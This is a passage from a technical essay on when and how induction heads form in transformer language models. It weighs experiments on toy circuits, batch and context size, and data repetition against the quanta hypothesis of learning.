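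The loss is a better test. Models use the same function to turn logits into probabilities, so suppose the percentages in the example are the probabilities of a correct token whose logit rises steadily. The losses are then 4.6, 2.7, 1.0 and 0.2 nats. They fall more and more slowly, which gives a convex curve without a bump, and the average of many such curves is also convex. The non-convex stretch that Olsson and colleagues found therefore cannot come from applying the loss formula to steadily rising logits. The model's predictions did begin to improve faster. The in-context learning score, which is a difference between two losses, rose in the same window.

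This answers the objection for induction, at least in the small models with closely spaced checkpoints. It doesn't show that the network changed suddenly inside, since two continuously growing numbers produce the same kind of jump in the solvable model. Xu found some evidence of earlier preparation in Pythia's strongest induction head. Xu estimated how many independent directions the head's outputs vary in, and this number rose from about 3 to 27 between 0.13 and 0.54 billion tokens, when the head still paid no special attention to the correct position. Xu cautions that the measure responds to specialisation of any kind, so the head may have been learning something other than induction then.

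## Whether the jump is one skill or several learned together

A skill can be discrete in at least three senses. The network's performance can change quickly, a standard that induction narrowly meets. The weights can also change quickly, without long preparation. Or the skill can be indivisible, with no parts that a network could learn separately. The quanta hypothesis is about indivisible skills, but most of the evidence from induction heads is about performance. Michaud concedes that discreteness in learning has no formal definition, so it matters which sense an experiment tests.

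Experiments on a trained model can't establish whether the jump is one skill or several learned together. Barez and colleagues point out that removing an induction head from a finished model shows only that the model needs the head at that point in training, not that the head's formation caused the ability to develop. To test for that cause, researchers have to intervene during training or study networks small enough to describe with a few equations.

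### How several parts can produce one jump

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, describe a toy model that has to learn three quantities but improves only through their product. If each quantity is a single number with a target of 1, the loss is

L = ½(1 − abc)²

and gradient descent changes a at the rate

da/dt = bc(1 − abc)

The equations for b and c have the same form. This is the two-number product of Nam and colleagues with a third number added.

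Suppose a, b and c all start at 0.01. They take about 98 units of time to reach 0.5, and then less than 2 more to reach 0.95. If c is held at 1 from the start, a and b reach 0.5 in about 4 units. If both b and c are held at 1, a reaches 0.5 in 0.7 units and there is no plateau, because a rises fastest at the beginning and slows as it approaches its target.

After 90 units, each number has grown tenfold, from 0.01 to 0.1, but the product is still only 0.001 and the loss has fallen by 0.2 percent. Someone watching only the loss would see almost no change for 90 units and then a jump.

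The number of parts also changes what determines when the skill appears. Halving the starting values adds about 0.7 time units to the wait when there are two parts, but doubles the wait when there are three. A three-part skill could therefore appear late because its parts started weak, even if it is often needed in the data.

### Supplying some of the parts from the start

Singh and colleagues tested this account on a real induction circuit. They trained a transformer with two attention layers of eight heads each and no multi-layer perceptrons. Each input was a handwritten character, its label, a second character, its label, and then a third character of the same class as one of the first two. The network had to give the matching label. The labels changed at random between sequences, so the network could not memorise which label went with which character.

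With five labels, random guessing would be right 20 percent of the time. The network first reached 50 percent accuracy by splitting its probability between the two labels in the context. It stayed there for a while, with a loss near ln 2 (0.69 nats), then improved abruptly to 99.99 percent. It also succeeded on characters that were not in its training data, so it had learned a general skill.

The researchers divided the circuit into three parts. The previous-token part marks each label with the character before it, the matching part finds the label whose mark matches the final character, and the copying part turns that label into the output. They then "clamped" some parts, replacing those parts' activations with ideal values throughout training, and let the rest of the network learn.

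| Supplied from the start | Left to learn | Course of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | All three parts | Long plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 iterations |
| Previous-token part | Matching and copying | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 75,000 iterations |
| Copying part | Previous-token part and matching | Short plateau, then a drop lasting about 50,000 iterations |
| Previous-token and matching parts | Copying | Smooth exponential decline |
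| Previous-token and copying parts | Matching | Close to an exponential decline |

The network still showed a jump when it had two or more parts left to learn, but the jump largely disappeared when only one was left. This is good evidence that the jump comes from the interaction between the parts, and the main pattern held across five sets of starting weights. One of the clamps made the task slightly easier than it should have been, because it supplied the previous-token information separately. An ordinary network has to extract that information from a vector that also holds the current token.

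The parts also respond to different features of the data. Singh and colleagues found that matching, but not copying, took longer to learn with more characters, while copying, but not matching, took much longer with more labels. Both changes delayed the jump. Every sequence in every version of the task required induction, so induction's use frequency was always 100 percent. The additive model has no term for difficulty, so it can't explain these delays. A defender of the model could say that each character has its own quantum, which becomes rarer as characters are added, but this fits badly with the network's success on characters it had not seen before.

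Induction in this network is therefore divisible in the sense that a network can learn any one part if it already has the others. This does not settle whether it would learn any part without the others, and the quanta theory can be defended on that point.

### Skills that help and skills that get in the way

In *The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning*, Reddy (2024) used a similar task with eight labelled items in the context and 32 possible labels. The network had two attention layers with one head each, followed by a small classifier that chose the label. Accuracy first rose slowly as the network learned that the answer was one of the labels in the context. Guessing among those eight gives 12.5 percent accuracy, compared with about 3 percent for guessing among all 32. Accuracy then rose abruptly to nearly 100 percent.

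Reddy tracked four internal measures in six training runs. The network's preference for labels in the context and its attention to them increased during the slow phase. Attention to the previous token and attention from the final item to the correct label appeared only at the jump.

A simplified model explains this order. Let s be the strength of previous-token attention, m the strength of matching, and c how well the classifier recognises the labels that the attention layers pass to it. With N items in the context and L possible labels,

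y = m eˢ / (eˢ + N)

z = c(eʸ − 1) / (eʸ + 2N)

z′ = c eʸ / (eʸ + 2N)

Loss = ln[1 + (N − 1)e^(−z) + (L − N)e^(−z′)]

Here y is the attention score of the correct label. The correct label's logit exceeds those of the other labels in the context by z, and those of labels outside the context by z′.

All three strengths start at zero. While c is zero, z and z′ are zero whatever the attention layers do, so improving attention gains nothing. While m is zero, y is zero whatever the value of s, so improving previous-token attention gains nothing either. Only c can improve at first. Increasing it rules out the 24 labels that are missing from the context, and this lowers the loss with an initial slope of

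(L − N) / (L(2N + 1)) = 24/544 ≈ 0.044

Once c is large enough, matching begins to lower the loss, and then previous-token attention does too. The two reinforce each other, and the loss drops steeply.

If the context contains every possible label, L equals N and the initial slope is zero. Reddy trained six networks on such a task with eight labels, and two learned induction while four settled on a worse solution. The easier skill of favouring labels from the context had therefore made induction much more reliable. Under the additive model, removing one skill should not affect another.

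*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) later partly revised this. It reduces the training of a small transformer to 19 numbers, three of which together make up an induction head. With training restricted to those three, the head formed in almost the same way and slightly sooner. This supports the idea of a few interacting parts, but here they needed no help from the rest of the network. Reddy's network also had a separate classifier to train, which may explain the difference.

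An easier skill can also cause delay. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, trained two-layer transformers on sequences from Markov chains, random processes in which the next symbol depends only on the current one. Each sequence came from a new chain, usually with two or three symbols, so the network had to work out the transition probabilities from the context. If symbol i has had Nᵢ successors so far, cᵢⱼ of which were j, the best estimate of the probability that j comes next is approximately

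(cᵢⱼ + 1) / (Nᵢ + k)

where k is the number of symbols. Suppose there are two symbols, A and B, and B has followed A in 7 of 8 cases. The estimate after another A is 8/10, or 0.8. If A and B are equally common overall, a network that only counts symbols would give B a probability of about 0.5.

The transformers first gave every symbol the same probability. They then improved quickly and reached a plateau, where their predictions were close to those from counting single symbols. After they improved quickly again, their predictions were close to those from counting pairs. One-layer transformers never made this second improvement. When the next symbol depended on the previous two, a transformer with three heads per layer went through four stages.

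This looks like the staircase that the quanta theory predicts for tokens that need several quanta, except that the pair-counting solution replaced the symbol-counting one instead of adding to it. The network's predictions moved away from symbol counts during the second drop. Edelman and colleagues also trained networks on chains where symbol counts were useless. These networks learned to count pairs much faster, even when tested on the original chains.

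Reddy's result is the opposite of this one, but both are evidence against independent skills. They may differ because of how the easier skill changes the weights. In Reddy's network, it trains the classifier, which induction also uses. In a simplified version of the Markov chain network, early training pushes the first layer to attend to the current symbol, which suits symbol counting, but induction needs that layer to attend to the previous symbol. The first layer gets a useful signal only after the second layer has begun to match symbols. Edelman and colleagues saw some signs of the same order in full transformers, but the evidence was less clear.

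Both tasks are much simpler than text. *Markov Chain Estimation with In-Context Learning* (2025) points out that the original Markov chain study assumes unlimited data, so the network never has a fixed set of chains it could memorise.

### Progress before the jump

Slow internal preparation followed by sudden improvement also occurs in tasks other than induction. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, 2022) examines sparse parity, the odd-or-even task that Michaud and colleagues later built on to demonstrate the quanta theory. If three of 100 bits are relevant, there are 161,700 possible sets of three. Knowing only two of the relevant bits doesn't help predict the answer, because the third still makes odd and even equally likely.

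The networks learned such tasks abruptly, but gradient descent gradually strengthens the correct solution throughout training. Neither the loss nor the error rate shows this progress. The analysis rules out a random search that finally found the right set.

If even the quanta in that demonstration develop gradually inside the network, the theory can't require the weights to change suddenly, so hidden progress in induction does not refute it.

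Induction seems to build up similarly in language models. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) divided training into intervals of 100 steps and estimated which training samples contributed most to the induction heads. These influential samples were spread evenly over training, even though the heads' induction scores jumped. The researchers then changed the data in the window when the heads emerged, from step 1,400 to 1,500. Influential samples from earlier or later in training worked better there than random ones, and induction still developed when the researchers masked 95 percent of the samples in the window.

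The jump therefore doesn't depend on a special batch of data arriving at the right moment. The masking result also suggests that much of the preparation was complete by step 1,400. The weights may not have changed at a steady pace, though, since in the toy model equal exposure to the data produces very little change early on and much more later.

Singh and colleagues found direct signs of this acceleration. They supplied ideal matching at checkpoints from ordinary training and measured how well the network could copy at each one. Copying improved abruptly across these checkpoints, whereas it had improved smoothly when they supplied ideal matching throughout training. Each part's weights change quickly during the jump only because the other parts have grown strong enough for further change to help.

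The order of events is harder to determine in a language model. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) retrained Pythia-14M, a very small language model, and saved a checkpoint every 100 steps for the first 20,000. The induction scores of the relevant heads began to rise just before the model's losses on repeated sequences became more closely linked, meaning that small changes to the weights affected them together. The lead is short and comes from a single run, so it is only weak evidence that attention changes first.

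### Several heads doing the same job

Even small networks spread induction over several heads. In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) studied a 3-million-parameter language model with two attention layers of eight heads each, including two previous-token heads and two induction heads. The circuit formed over two successive stages of training, which ended at steps 9,000 and 17,500 of 50,000, so its parts could have formed at different times. Three more models with different starting weights and data order developed in broadly the same way.

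Induction could be several quanta, one for each of these heads, or one quantum, the ability to copy, that all of these heads carry. Singh and colleagues trained a network whose heads they could switch on and off, which helps to decide between these descriptions. All eight second-layer heads showed some induction, and three first-layer heads attended to the previous token. The connections were many-to-many, so one previous-token head could supply several induction heads, and one induction head could draw on several previous-token heads.

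Removing any one second-layer head had almost no effect, except that removing the strongest lowered accuracy by about 1 percentage point. The strongest head alone reached 98 percent, as did the other seven together. Singh and colleagues call the heads additive because performance improves as more of them operate, but the quanta model requires the gains from separate quanta to sum. Guessing between the two labels gives 50 percent accuracy, so the strongest head gains 48 points and the other seven together also gain 48. If these were separate quanta, all eight heads should gain 96 points, but they gain only 50.

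The jump is therefore better described as one quantum carried by many heads. This description also fits how the heads responsible for copying change over training in larger models. However, the heads were not perfect duplicates. When the researchers forced each head to attend to the correct label, the strongest head made relatively more mistakes copying two of the five labels, and two weaker heads made almost none on those labels. This could be a division of labour, but the strongest head made only 58 mistakes in 78,400 sequences, and other tests of the idea gave mixed results.

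Redundant induction heads raise another problem for the theory. When Singh and colleagues trained networks with only one second-layer head active, each network learned the task, but later than the full network did. The full network therefore uses its spare capacity to learn the same skill sooner. To explain why loss falls as networks grow, Michaud and colleagues assume that each quantum takes up a fixed number of parameters. If larger networks use some of their parameters for redundant heads, the number of quanta grows more slowly than the network.

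A head can also serve more than one skill. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) cites research in which competing strategies used the same induction heads at different points in training. The number of heads could therefore be higher or lower than the number of skills.

### Whether the parts are useful on their own

A defender of the theory can accept all this and say that a quantum is a functional unit, the smallest piece of learning that lowers the loss. In a parity task, for example, a network that has found two of the three relevant bits has made progress, but it has not acquired a smaller skill. Similarly, the parts of the induction circuit need not count as quanta if none of them lowers the loss without the others.

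This reply is reasonable and testable. If a previous-token head lowers the loss before induction heads form, it is useful on its own and should count as its own quantum.

The artificial tasks mostly support the defence. In Reddy's network, previous-token attention appeared only at the jump. In the simplified Markov chain model, looking one symbol back had no clear benefit in the first layer until the second layer had begun to match. But the previous token has many other uses in English that these tasks mostly lack. For instance, the next word after "in order" is often "to", and a model with access only to "order" would predict "to" less confidently. A previous-token head gives the model access to "in", which helps even if the phrase hasn't appeared earlier in the context.

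Singh and colleagues came closer to a direct test. At each checkpoint, they removed the direct connection from the first-layer heads to the output but kept what those heads supplied to the second layer. This raised the loss before the jump, but lowered accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points at the end of training. So some first-layer heads were directly useful before induction formed. The researchers suggest these heads had learned skip-trigrams, simple rules in which an earlier token and the current one together predict the next. But they removed the connections of all eight heads at once, and only three of the heads became previous-token heads, so the useful ones may have been among the other five.

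Copying is harder to defend as part of induction. In this task, the network learned to favour labels from the context well before it could match them to characters. This lowered the loss from ln 5 to ln 2 (1.61 to 0.69 nats), more than half of the total improvement. Copying counts as part of induction only if the later circuit uses the same components. In Reddy's network it does, because induction relies on the classifier trained in the slow phase. In Singh and colleagues' network it may not, because the first-layer heads contributed early on and the second-layer heads later took over.

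The theory could treat favouring tokens from the context as one quantum and matching as another. The jump would then mark when the model learns matching, along with the previous-token attention that matching needs, rather than induction as a whole. Each quantum would still be indivisible, but if matching relies on the earlier skill, the two would not be independent, and the theory would have to allow some quanta to be prerequisites for others.

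The decisive experiment for the previous-token head would be to remove the previous-token heads from a language model trained on ordinary text, at closely spaced checkpoints from before induction forms, and measure the loss on tokens that do not continue any earlier repetition. None of these studies did this. If the loss rose, previous-token attention would be a quantum by the defence's own standard, and the smeared-key result would count against the additive model.

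## What sets the time at which induction heads form

In the additive model, how often the training text uses a skill determines when a network learns it. Repetition is common in all ordinary English, so induction heads should form after broadly similar amounts of training. Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, found that they appeared after about 64 million tokens in a two-layer model but about 2 billion in the Pythia models, a thirtyfold difference. Frequency can't explain this difference, because Pythia's training text contains more repetition than the web text used for the small model.

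Aoyama and Wilcox studied how well a model's predictions match the time people take to read each word. The match is best early in training and then gets worse. Earlier work had put this peak at about 2 billion tokens and suggested that the number mattered in itself. When Aoyama and Wilcox trained small models with different batch sizes, the peak shifted with the formation of specialised attention heads in three of four sets of reading data. They concluded that the timing depends on the number of weight updates as well as the number of tokens, and left the exact relationship to later work.

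### A formula from batch size and context size

Aoyama, Wilcox and Nathan Schneider give that relationship in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, written for the 2026 ICML machine learning conference. The inputs to the relationship are the batch size B, which is the number of text sequences the network processes before each update, and the context size C, which is the number of tokens in each sequence.

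The researchers trained models with the GPT-2 architecture on a billion tokens of web text. In one series they kept the context at 1,024 tokens and varied the batch from 4 to 512 sequences. In another they kept the batch at 16 and varied the context from 4 to 2,048 tokens. Most of these models had two layers and 50 million parameters, but they also trained seven with 125 million parameters and seven with 350 million, and added six Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion. No induction heads formed with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer, and excluding those runs left 35 models.

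For each model, they took the first break point in the prefix-matching curve as the date. A regression on the logarithms then gave the number of updates before formation:

U = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 C^0.62)

Each update processes B × C tokens, so the number of tokens is

N = e^13.26 B^0.63 C^0.38

The correlation between predicted and observed tokens is 0.986. This overstates how well the formula works, because both token counts include the factor B × C, which varies about 4,000-fold across the models. Even a rule that predicted the same number of updates for every model would produce a high correlation. In a stricter test, the researchers fitted the formula to 28 models and used it to predict updates for the other seven. Over five such splits, it explained between 77 and 93 percent of the variation in updates, which is still good for a formula with two inputs.

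The formula also roughly reproduces the thirtyfold spread. It gives 19 million tokens for a model with a batch of 4 and a context of 1,024, and 820 million for Pythia, a ratio of 43. Both figures are lower than those of Aoyama and Wilcox, who dated formation by the first checkpoint above a threshold rather than the start of the rise.

Adding the number of parameters to the regression made no significant difference. This is consistent with the additive model, in which a network's size limits how many quanta it can learn but not when it learns the early ones. But the 95 percent confidence interval is wide, ranging from induction heads forming 45 percent sooner to 78 percent later in a model with 100 times as many parameters. In addition, all the models above 350 million parameters were Pythia models, which share one batch size and one context size.

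Chance differences between runs are small by comparison. The researchers repeated six of the configurations with two more random seeds, and the standard deviation of the formation times was between 2 and 16 percent. Refitting the formula to these runs changed the batch exponent from −0.37 to −0.47, so the exponent depends somewhat on which configurations are included in the fit.

### Counting examples or counting updates

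Michaud and colleagues' two rules for learning time predict different results when batch size varies. At a given context size, the share of tokens that use induction is the same for every batch size. The example rule, which is based on the number of relevant examples, therefore predicts that induction heads form after the same number of tokens at every batch size, while the step rule predicts that they form after the same number of updates.

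The table compares the formula with the averages over three seeds, for a context of 1,024 tokens.

| Batch size | Updates, formula | Updates, observed | Tokens, formula | Tokens, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2,800 | 3,210 | 46 million | 53 million |
| 128 | 1,300 | 970 | 170 million | 127 million |
| 512 | 780 | 810 | 407 million | 426 million |

Neither the example rule nor the step rule fits. Starting from 2,800 updates at a batch size of 16, the example rule predicts about 87 updates at a batch size of 512, and the step rule predicts 2,800, while the formula gives 780. The example rule requires a batch exponent of −1 and the step rule requires 0, but the estimate is −0.37, with a confidence interval from −0.45 to −0.29. Neither rule fits when formation time is measured by logit attribution, copying accuracy or mean rank either, since these measures give exponents between −0.38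 and −0.59.

Each rule may still hold at one end of the range. In the repeated runs, increasing the batch from 16 to 128 cut the number of updates by a factor of 3.3, but going from 128 to 512 cut it by a factor of only 1.2. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* relates this levelling-off to the critical batch size. A larger batch gives a less noisy estimate of the gradient, but beyond the critical size the estimate is already good and more examples add little.

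A simple way to combine the rules is to suppose that a network needs S updates whatever the batch size, plus enough further updates to process E sequences:

U = S + E/B

The observed dates for batches of 16 and 512 give an S of about 735 and an E of about 39,700. The combined rule then predicts 1,045 updates for a batch of 128, close to the observed 970, whereas a power law through the same two points predicts about 1,410. The closer fit would lend some support to the additive model, which could include both rules at once, but the date for a batch of 128 falls between checkpoints at 100 and 200 million tokens, or 760 and 1,530 updates, so the data can't firmly exclude the power law. Extra seeds don't narrow this range because every run used the same checkpoints.

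The learning rate is a more serious complication. The researchers used the same peak rate, 0.0005, for all their own models, so the exponent of −0.37 describes the effect of batch size at that one rate. Developers often raise the learning rate along with the batch size, because a less noisy gradient makes larger steps safe. If the rate had been tuned to each batch size, the large-batch models might have needed fewer updates, which would bring the results closer to the example rule.

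The learning rate also changed during each run, rising over the first 1 percent of updates and then declining along a cosine curve. With a batch of 512, the run lasted about 1,900 updates and the heads formed 43 percent of the way through, after the rate had begun to fall. With a batch of 16, they formed 5 percent of the way through, but the initial rise took up about 600 of the 3,210 updates before formation. If the rate eventually fell to zero, each effect was equivalent to losing roughly 10 to 15 percent of the updates before formation, so the two should largely cancel when the batch sizes are compared.

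The learning rate matters more when the formula is applied to other models. Olsson and colleagues trained their small models on about a million tokens per update, with a context of 8,192. The formula predicts that induction heads would form in this setup after about 360 updates, or 0.4 billion tokens, but they formed between about 1 and 3 billion. Some error is likely because the context is four times the longest one in the regression. The learning rate was also still rising until 1.5 billion tokens, and at 0.4 billion it was only about a quarter of its peak. If progress is proportional to the learning rate and the peak rates were similar, the models would need about 1.1 billion tokens to make the same progress as in 360 updates at the full rate. This rough calculation accounts for much of the gap.

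### Why context size is harder to interpret

Lengthening the context increases the number of tokens per update, as enlarging the batch does, but it also makes repetition more common, because a token is more likely to have occurred before if the model can see more of the text. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* reports how often tokens recur in web text at each context size, and how often the token after them recurs too. Multiplying these two rates gives roughly the share of tokens that complete a repeated pair, which induction would predict correctly.

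| Context size | Updates before formation (batch of 16) | Tokens completing a repeated pair | Updates × share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 20,300 | 1.2% | 248 |
| 256 | 6,700 | 3.0% | 201 |
| 1,024 | 3,200 | 6.3% | 203 |
| 2,048 | 2,900 | 8.9% | 255 |

The last column is almost constant. Taken alone, this matches the step rule's prediction, since the number of updates is inversely proportional to use frequency. The example rule fits poorly, because the number of completed pairs the network processes before formation rises from about 250,000 to over 8 million.

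The agreement with the step rule may be a coincidence. The number of tokens per update also rises 32-fold from the first row to the last. A 32-fold increase in batch size, which doesn't change the frequency of repetition, cut the number of updates by a factor of 4, while the increase in context cut it by a factor of 7. If extra tokens per update help as much in both cases, they account for most of the reduction, and the sevenfold increase in repetition accounts for only a factor of about 1.8. Separating the two effects requires varying repetition at a fixed batch and context size, which the same researchers also did.

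A longer context also has a drawback, because the induction head has more positions to search and the earlier occurrence may be further back. The researchers cite an artificial recall task in which longer contexts delayed learning. In their own models with a batch of 128, they saw signs that formation came later again at the longest contexts, up to 4,096 tokens. They suggest, but don't claim to have established, that the benefits of more tokens and more repetition level off while the search keeps getting harder. If so, the formula applies only up to a certain context size.

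### Changing the date without changing the data

Batch size and context size affect how a network receives its data. Olsson and colleagues' smeared-key experiment tests the additive model more cleanly because it kept the data the same and changed what the network had to learn.

The smeared key at position j is a mixture of two ordinary keys:

new kⱼ = s kⱼ + (1 − s) kⱼ₋₁

Each head learns its own value of s, a number between 0 and 1, during training. When s is below 1, a head can retrieve "sat" as the word that followed "cat" without a previous-token head.

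Olsson and colleagues predicted that if induction heads were the main source of in-context learning, one-layer models should be able to show the whole improvement, and deeper models might show it earlier than usual. If induction heads were only one of several sources, part of the improvement should come early and the rest at the usual time. The results matched the first prediction. The in-context learning score jumped even in one-layer models, and it jumped earlier than usual in deeper ones.

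Apart from the smeared keys, the smeared-key models were the same as the ordinary small models. They saw the same text in the same order, with the same batch size, context size and learning-rate schedule, so the frequency of useful repetition was identical at every step. Frequency alone therefore cannot have set when induction heads formed, because that time changed. One-layer models formed them early in training with smeared keys and never formed them otherwise.

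Smeared keys may also help with other tasks, such as recognising two-word phrases, and the in-context learning score would include that benefit. Each model was trained only once, so the experiment is better evidence for the direction of the shift than for its size. Even so, the induction heads and the score shifted together, and the direction fits the toy model of Singh and colleagues, where supplying one of the three parts made induction heads form much sooner.

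Skills in the same network can differ in starting strength and in how many parts they need, so a rare skill that is easy to learn could come before a common one that is hard. That order would contradict the rule that networks learn quanta in order of use. In Nam and colleagues' solvable version of the additive model, when a skill is learned already depends on its starting strength as well as its frequency. A defender of the additive model could answer that the experiment changed the network and that the model only compares skills within one network, but these differences also exist within one network.

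Increasing model size from 50 million to 6.9 billion parameters had no detectable effect on when induction heads formed, but adding one extra parameter per head did change it. The timing seems to depend on how much of the circuit the network has to learn, and an ordinary transformer has to learn the same parts at any size.

### Whether induction is the first quantum

These dates also allow a test of Michaud's suggestion that induction is the first quantum in the sequence. Under the step rule, if the first quantum takes T tokens at a fixed batch size, the number of quanta learned after S tokens is

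n = (S/T)^(1/(α+1))

Suppose induction is the first quantum and forms at 2.5 billion tokens, the start of the window that Olsson and colleagues reported. The Pythia models trained on about 300 billion tokens, and Michaud and colleagues measured an α of 0.083 from them. This gives

n = (300/2.5)^(1/1.083) = 120^0.923 ≈ 83

A fully trained Pythia model would then have only 83 skills and pieces of knowledge. Each token depends on one quantum in the additive model, so about two-thirds of all tokens would depend on a quantum that the Pythia model lacked. This isn't credible, because finishing common words that span several tokens would alone require more than 83 pieces of knowledge.

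Adjusting the inputs doesn't help much. The first induction head in Pythia 1B crossed Xu's threshold between 1.1 and 2.1 billion tokens, which raises the count to between 98 and 177. Michaud and colleagues saw a weaker dependence on frequency in their artificial task, with learning time proportional to p^−0.81. Using that relationship with the original date of 2.5 billion tokens gives a count of about 235.

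The problem is more obvious in the small models. With a batch size of 512, induction heads formed after 810 of about 1,900 updates, so by the same calculation the network finished training with two quanta. With a batch size of 4, the run was much longer and the network finished with 39. The batch-4 model should therefore have had the lowest final loss, but the loss fell as the batch size grew from 4 to 64 and rose beyond that. Noisy updates may have raised the loss at the smallest batch sizes regardless of the number of quanta.

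One of the assumptions must be wrong, but induction is too widely useful for the problem to be solved by dropping the obvious candidate, that induction is the first quantum. If it is the r-th quantum instead, the count becomes 83 × r, so a model with 10,000 quanta would need induction to be about 120th. The additive model gives the 120th quantum a use frequency of 0.044 percent, or one token in about 2,250, whereas about 6 percent of tokens in web text complete a repeated pair when the context is 1,024 tokens. At a frequency of 0.044 percent, induction would have to save more than 20 nats per use on average to lower the mean loss by just 0.01 nats, while a model that guesses evenly among 50,000 tokens has a loss of only about 11 nats.

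The better assumption to drop is that learning time depends only on frequency. Induction can be among the most useful quanta and still form late because a network has to assemble several parts. The time at which it forms is then weak evidence of how long simpler quanta take to learn, and the limit of 83 no longer follows. The smeared-key result independently supports dropping this assumption.

Dropping this assumption also explains what models learn before induction. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* cites earlier studies in which models learned which tokens tend to follow others before they formed induction heads. If all this knowledge is one quantum, induction is second at best, and the count only doubles to 166. If each pair of tokens is its own quantum, the predicted order is wrong, because even the most common pairs occur less often than induction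 is useful. Difficulty explains the order in both cases, since a network can learn common pairs without connecting heads in different layers, as induction requires.

Induction may not be the first skill to produce specialised attention. Aoyama and Wilcox also measured how closely heads follow the grammatical links between words, such as between a verb and its subject. In the Pythia models this measure rose sharply at about 0.5 billion tokens, while prefix matching passed its threshold at about 2 billion. The thresholds aren't comparable, so the size of the lead is uncertain. Many grammatical links join neighbouring words, so previous-token heads could produce part of the rise. If they did, they formed well before induction, probably because they were already useful for something else.

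## How the frequency of repetition in the data changes formation

An experimenter can test the effect of repetition by training several networks with the same architecture, batch size, context size and total number of tokens, and changing only how often pairs of tokens recur. Varying the context size wouldn't isolate this effect, because a longer context also increases the number of tokens per update. For each network, the experimenter records whether induction heads form, when the prefix-matching score begins to rise, and how steeply it rises.

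Under the additive model, less repetition should make induction heads start forming later and take longer to form, but it should never prevent them from forming.

### Repetition in ordinary text

*Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* includes this test on web text. Adding or deleting repeated pairs would have broken up sentences, so the researchers cut the text into chunks of 64 tokens, the length of the context, and selected chunks by whether they contained a repeated pair. (With a context of 1,024 tokens, almost every chunk would contain one.) The paper's plots show eight levels, with between 30 and 100 percent of the chunks containing at least one repeated pair.

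More repetition made the prefix-matching score rise more steeply (rank correlation 0.93, p = 0.002) and reach a higher final value. Networks trained with more repetition also tended to form induction heads sooner, but the correlation between repetition and the emergence point was weaker (−0.64, p = 0.12). The researchers conclude that repetition changes how steeply the score rises but not when induction heads emerge.

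The data are too weak to support the second half of that conclusion. The network with the least repetition never formed induction heads, so the researchers left it out of the correlation, which leaves seven points. With seven points, a correlation has to reach about 0.79 in size to be significant at the 5 percent level. If repetition had no effect on when induction heads form, a correlation at least as strong as the observed one would still turn up about one time in eight. An approximate 95 percent confidence interval for the true correlation runs from −0.94 to 0.2, so the results are compatible with both no relation and a nearly perfect negative one. The estimate is negative, as the additive model predicts.

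The correlation depends heavily on whether the failed run is included. That run had the least repetition, and if it had eventually formed induction heads, it would have done so later than all the others. Ranking it last changes the correlation to −0.76 and the p value to about 0.03. This ranking assumes the run would eventually have formed induction heads, which may be wrong. If it is, the additive model has a different problem, because it doesn't allow for a frequency below which induction never forms.

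The predictions also differ in the size of the shift. If chunks with repetition contain the same number of repeated pairs on average in every training set, the network at 100 percent was trained on 2.5 times as many repeated pairs as the network at 40 percent. The step rule then predicts that the 40 percent network needs 2.5 times as many updates. The weaker dependence that Michaud and colleagues found in their parity task predicts 2.1 times as many. Liu and colleagues found that with Adam, a tenfold difference in frequency only doubled the learning time, which predicts 1.3 times as many.

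With a batch of 16 and a context of 64, induction heads formed after about 21 million tokens of ordinary web text. Repeated runs varied by about 15 percent, and the checkpoints at that stage were 10 million tokens apart. If heads formed at similar times in the repetition runs, the test could easily have missed a 1.3-fold shift, but it should have shown a clear ordering for a 2.5-fold shift. The result is therefore some evidence against the step rule and almost none against a weaker effect of frequency.

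The failed run is harder to explain. Going from 40 to 30 percent reduces the number of repeated pairs by a quarter, so under the step rule, formation should take a third longer, but the heads failed to form in a billion tokens. This was a single run, so chance may have played a part. Selecting chunks also changes the vocabulary and style of the data, because repetitive passages, such as lists and legal notices, differ from other text in both.

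Whether the steeper slope fits the additive model depends on the time axis. Stretching a learning curve in time flattens it on a linear axis, but on a logarithmic axis it only moves the curve sideways and leaves its slope unchanged. The researchers plot their curves on a logarithmic axis. If they also fitted the slopes on it, the additive model predicts a change in date with no change in slope, the reverse of what they report. The difference in final scores is also unexpected, because every skill in the solvable model eventually reaches the same strength, however rare it is.

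### Frequency and reliability

The proportion of chunks with a repeated pair is a crude measure because it counts a chunk with one repeated pair the same as a chunk with ten. The researchers therefore defined two finer measures. Frequency (F) is the share of tokens that have already occurred in the context. Reliability (R) is how often such a token is followed by the same token as before.

In the ten-token sequence A B C D E F A B E F, the last four tokens have all occurred before, so the frequency, which measures how often the network has a chance to copy, is 4/10. The second A is followed by B again and the second E by F again, but the second B is followed by E instead of C, and nothing follows the last F. The reliability, which measures how often copying gives the right answer, is therefore 2/4.

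To control both measures, the researchers generated artificial text from counts of which tokens follow which in web text, using a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens. Each sequence had 64 tokens, and the first 32 were all different. In the second half, the researchers made tokens and pairs recur at the chosen rates. They trained 60 networks, one for each combination of ten frequencies from 0.01 to 0.9 and six reliabilities from 0.1 to 0.9, and recorded each network's best prefix-matching score at the end of training.

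The networks fell into two groups with a clear boundary between them. On one side they had strong induction heads, and on the other they had none. At a frequency of 0.1, induction heads formed at every reliability except 0.1 and 0.2. At a reliability of 0.1, they never formed, even at a frequency of 0.9. The researchers summarised the results with a fitted formula,

Score ≈ σ(4.30 × (0.472 ln F + 1.251 ln R + 2.322))

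where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x). The predicted score is 0.5 when

R = 0.156 × F^−0.378

The coefficient for reliability is more than twice that for frequency, so doubling reliability helps much more than doubling frequency. Logit attribution and the mean rank of the correct token give about the same boundary. Copying accuracy improves more gradually near that boundary.

### Whether one number can replace two

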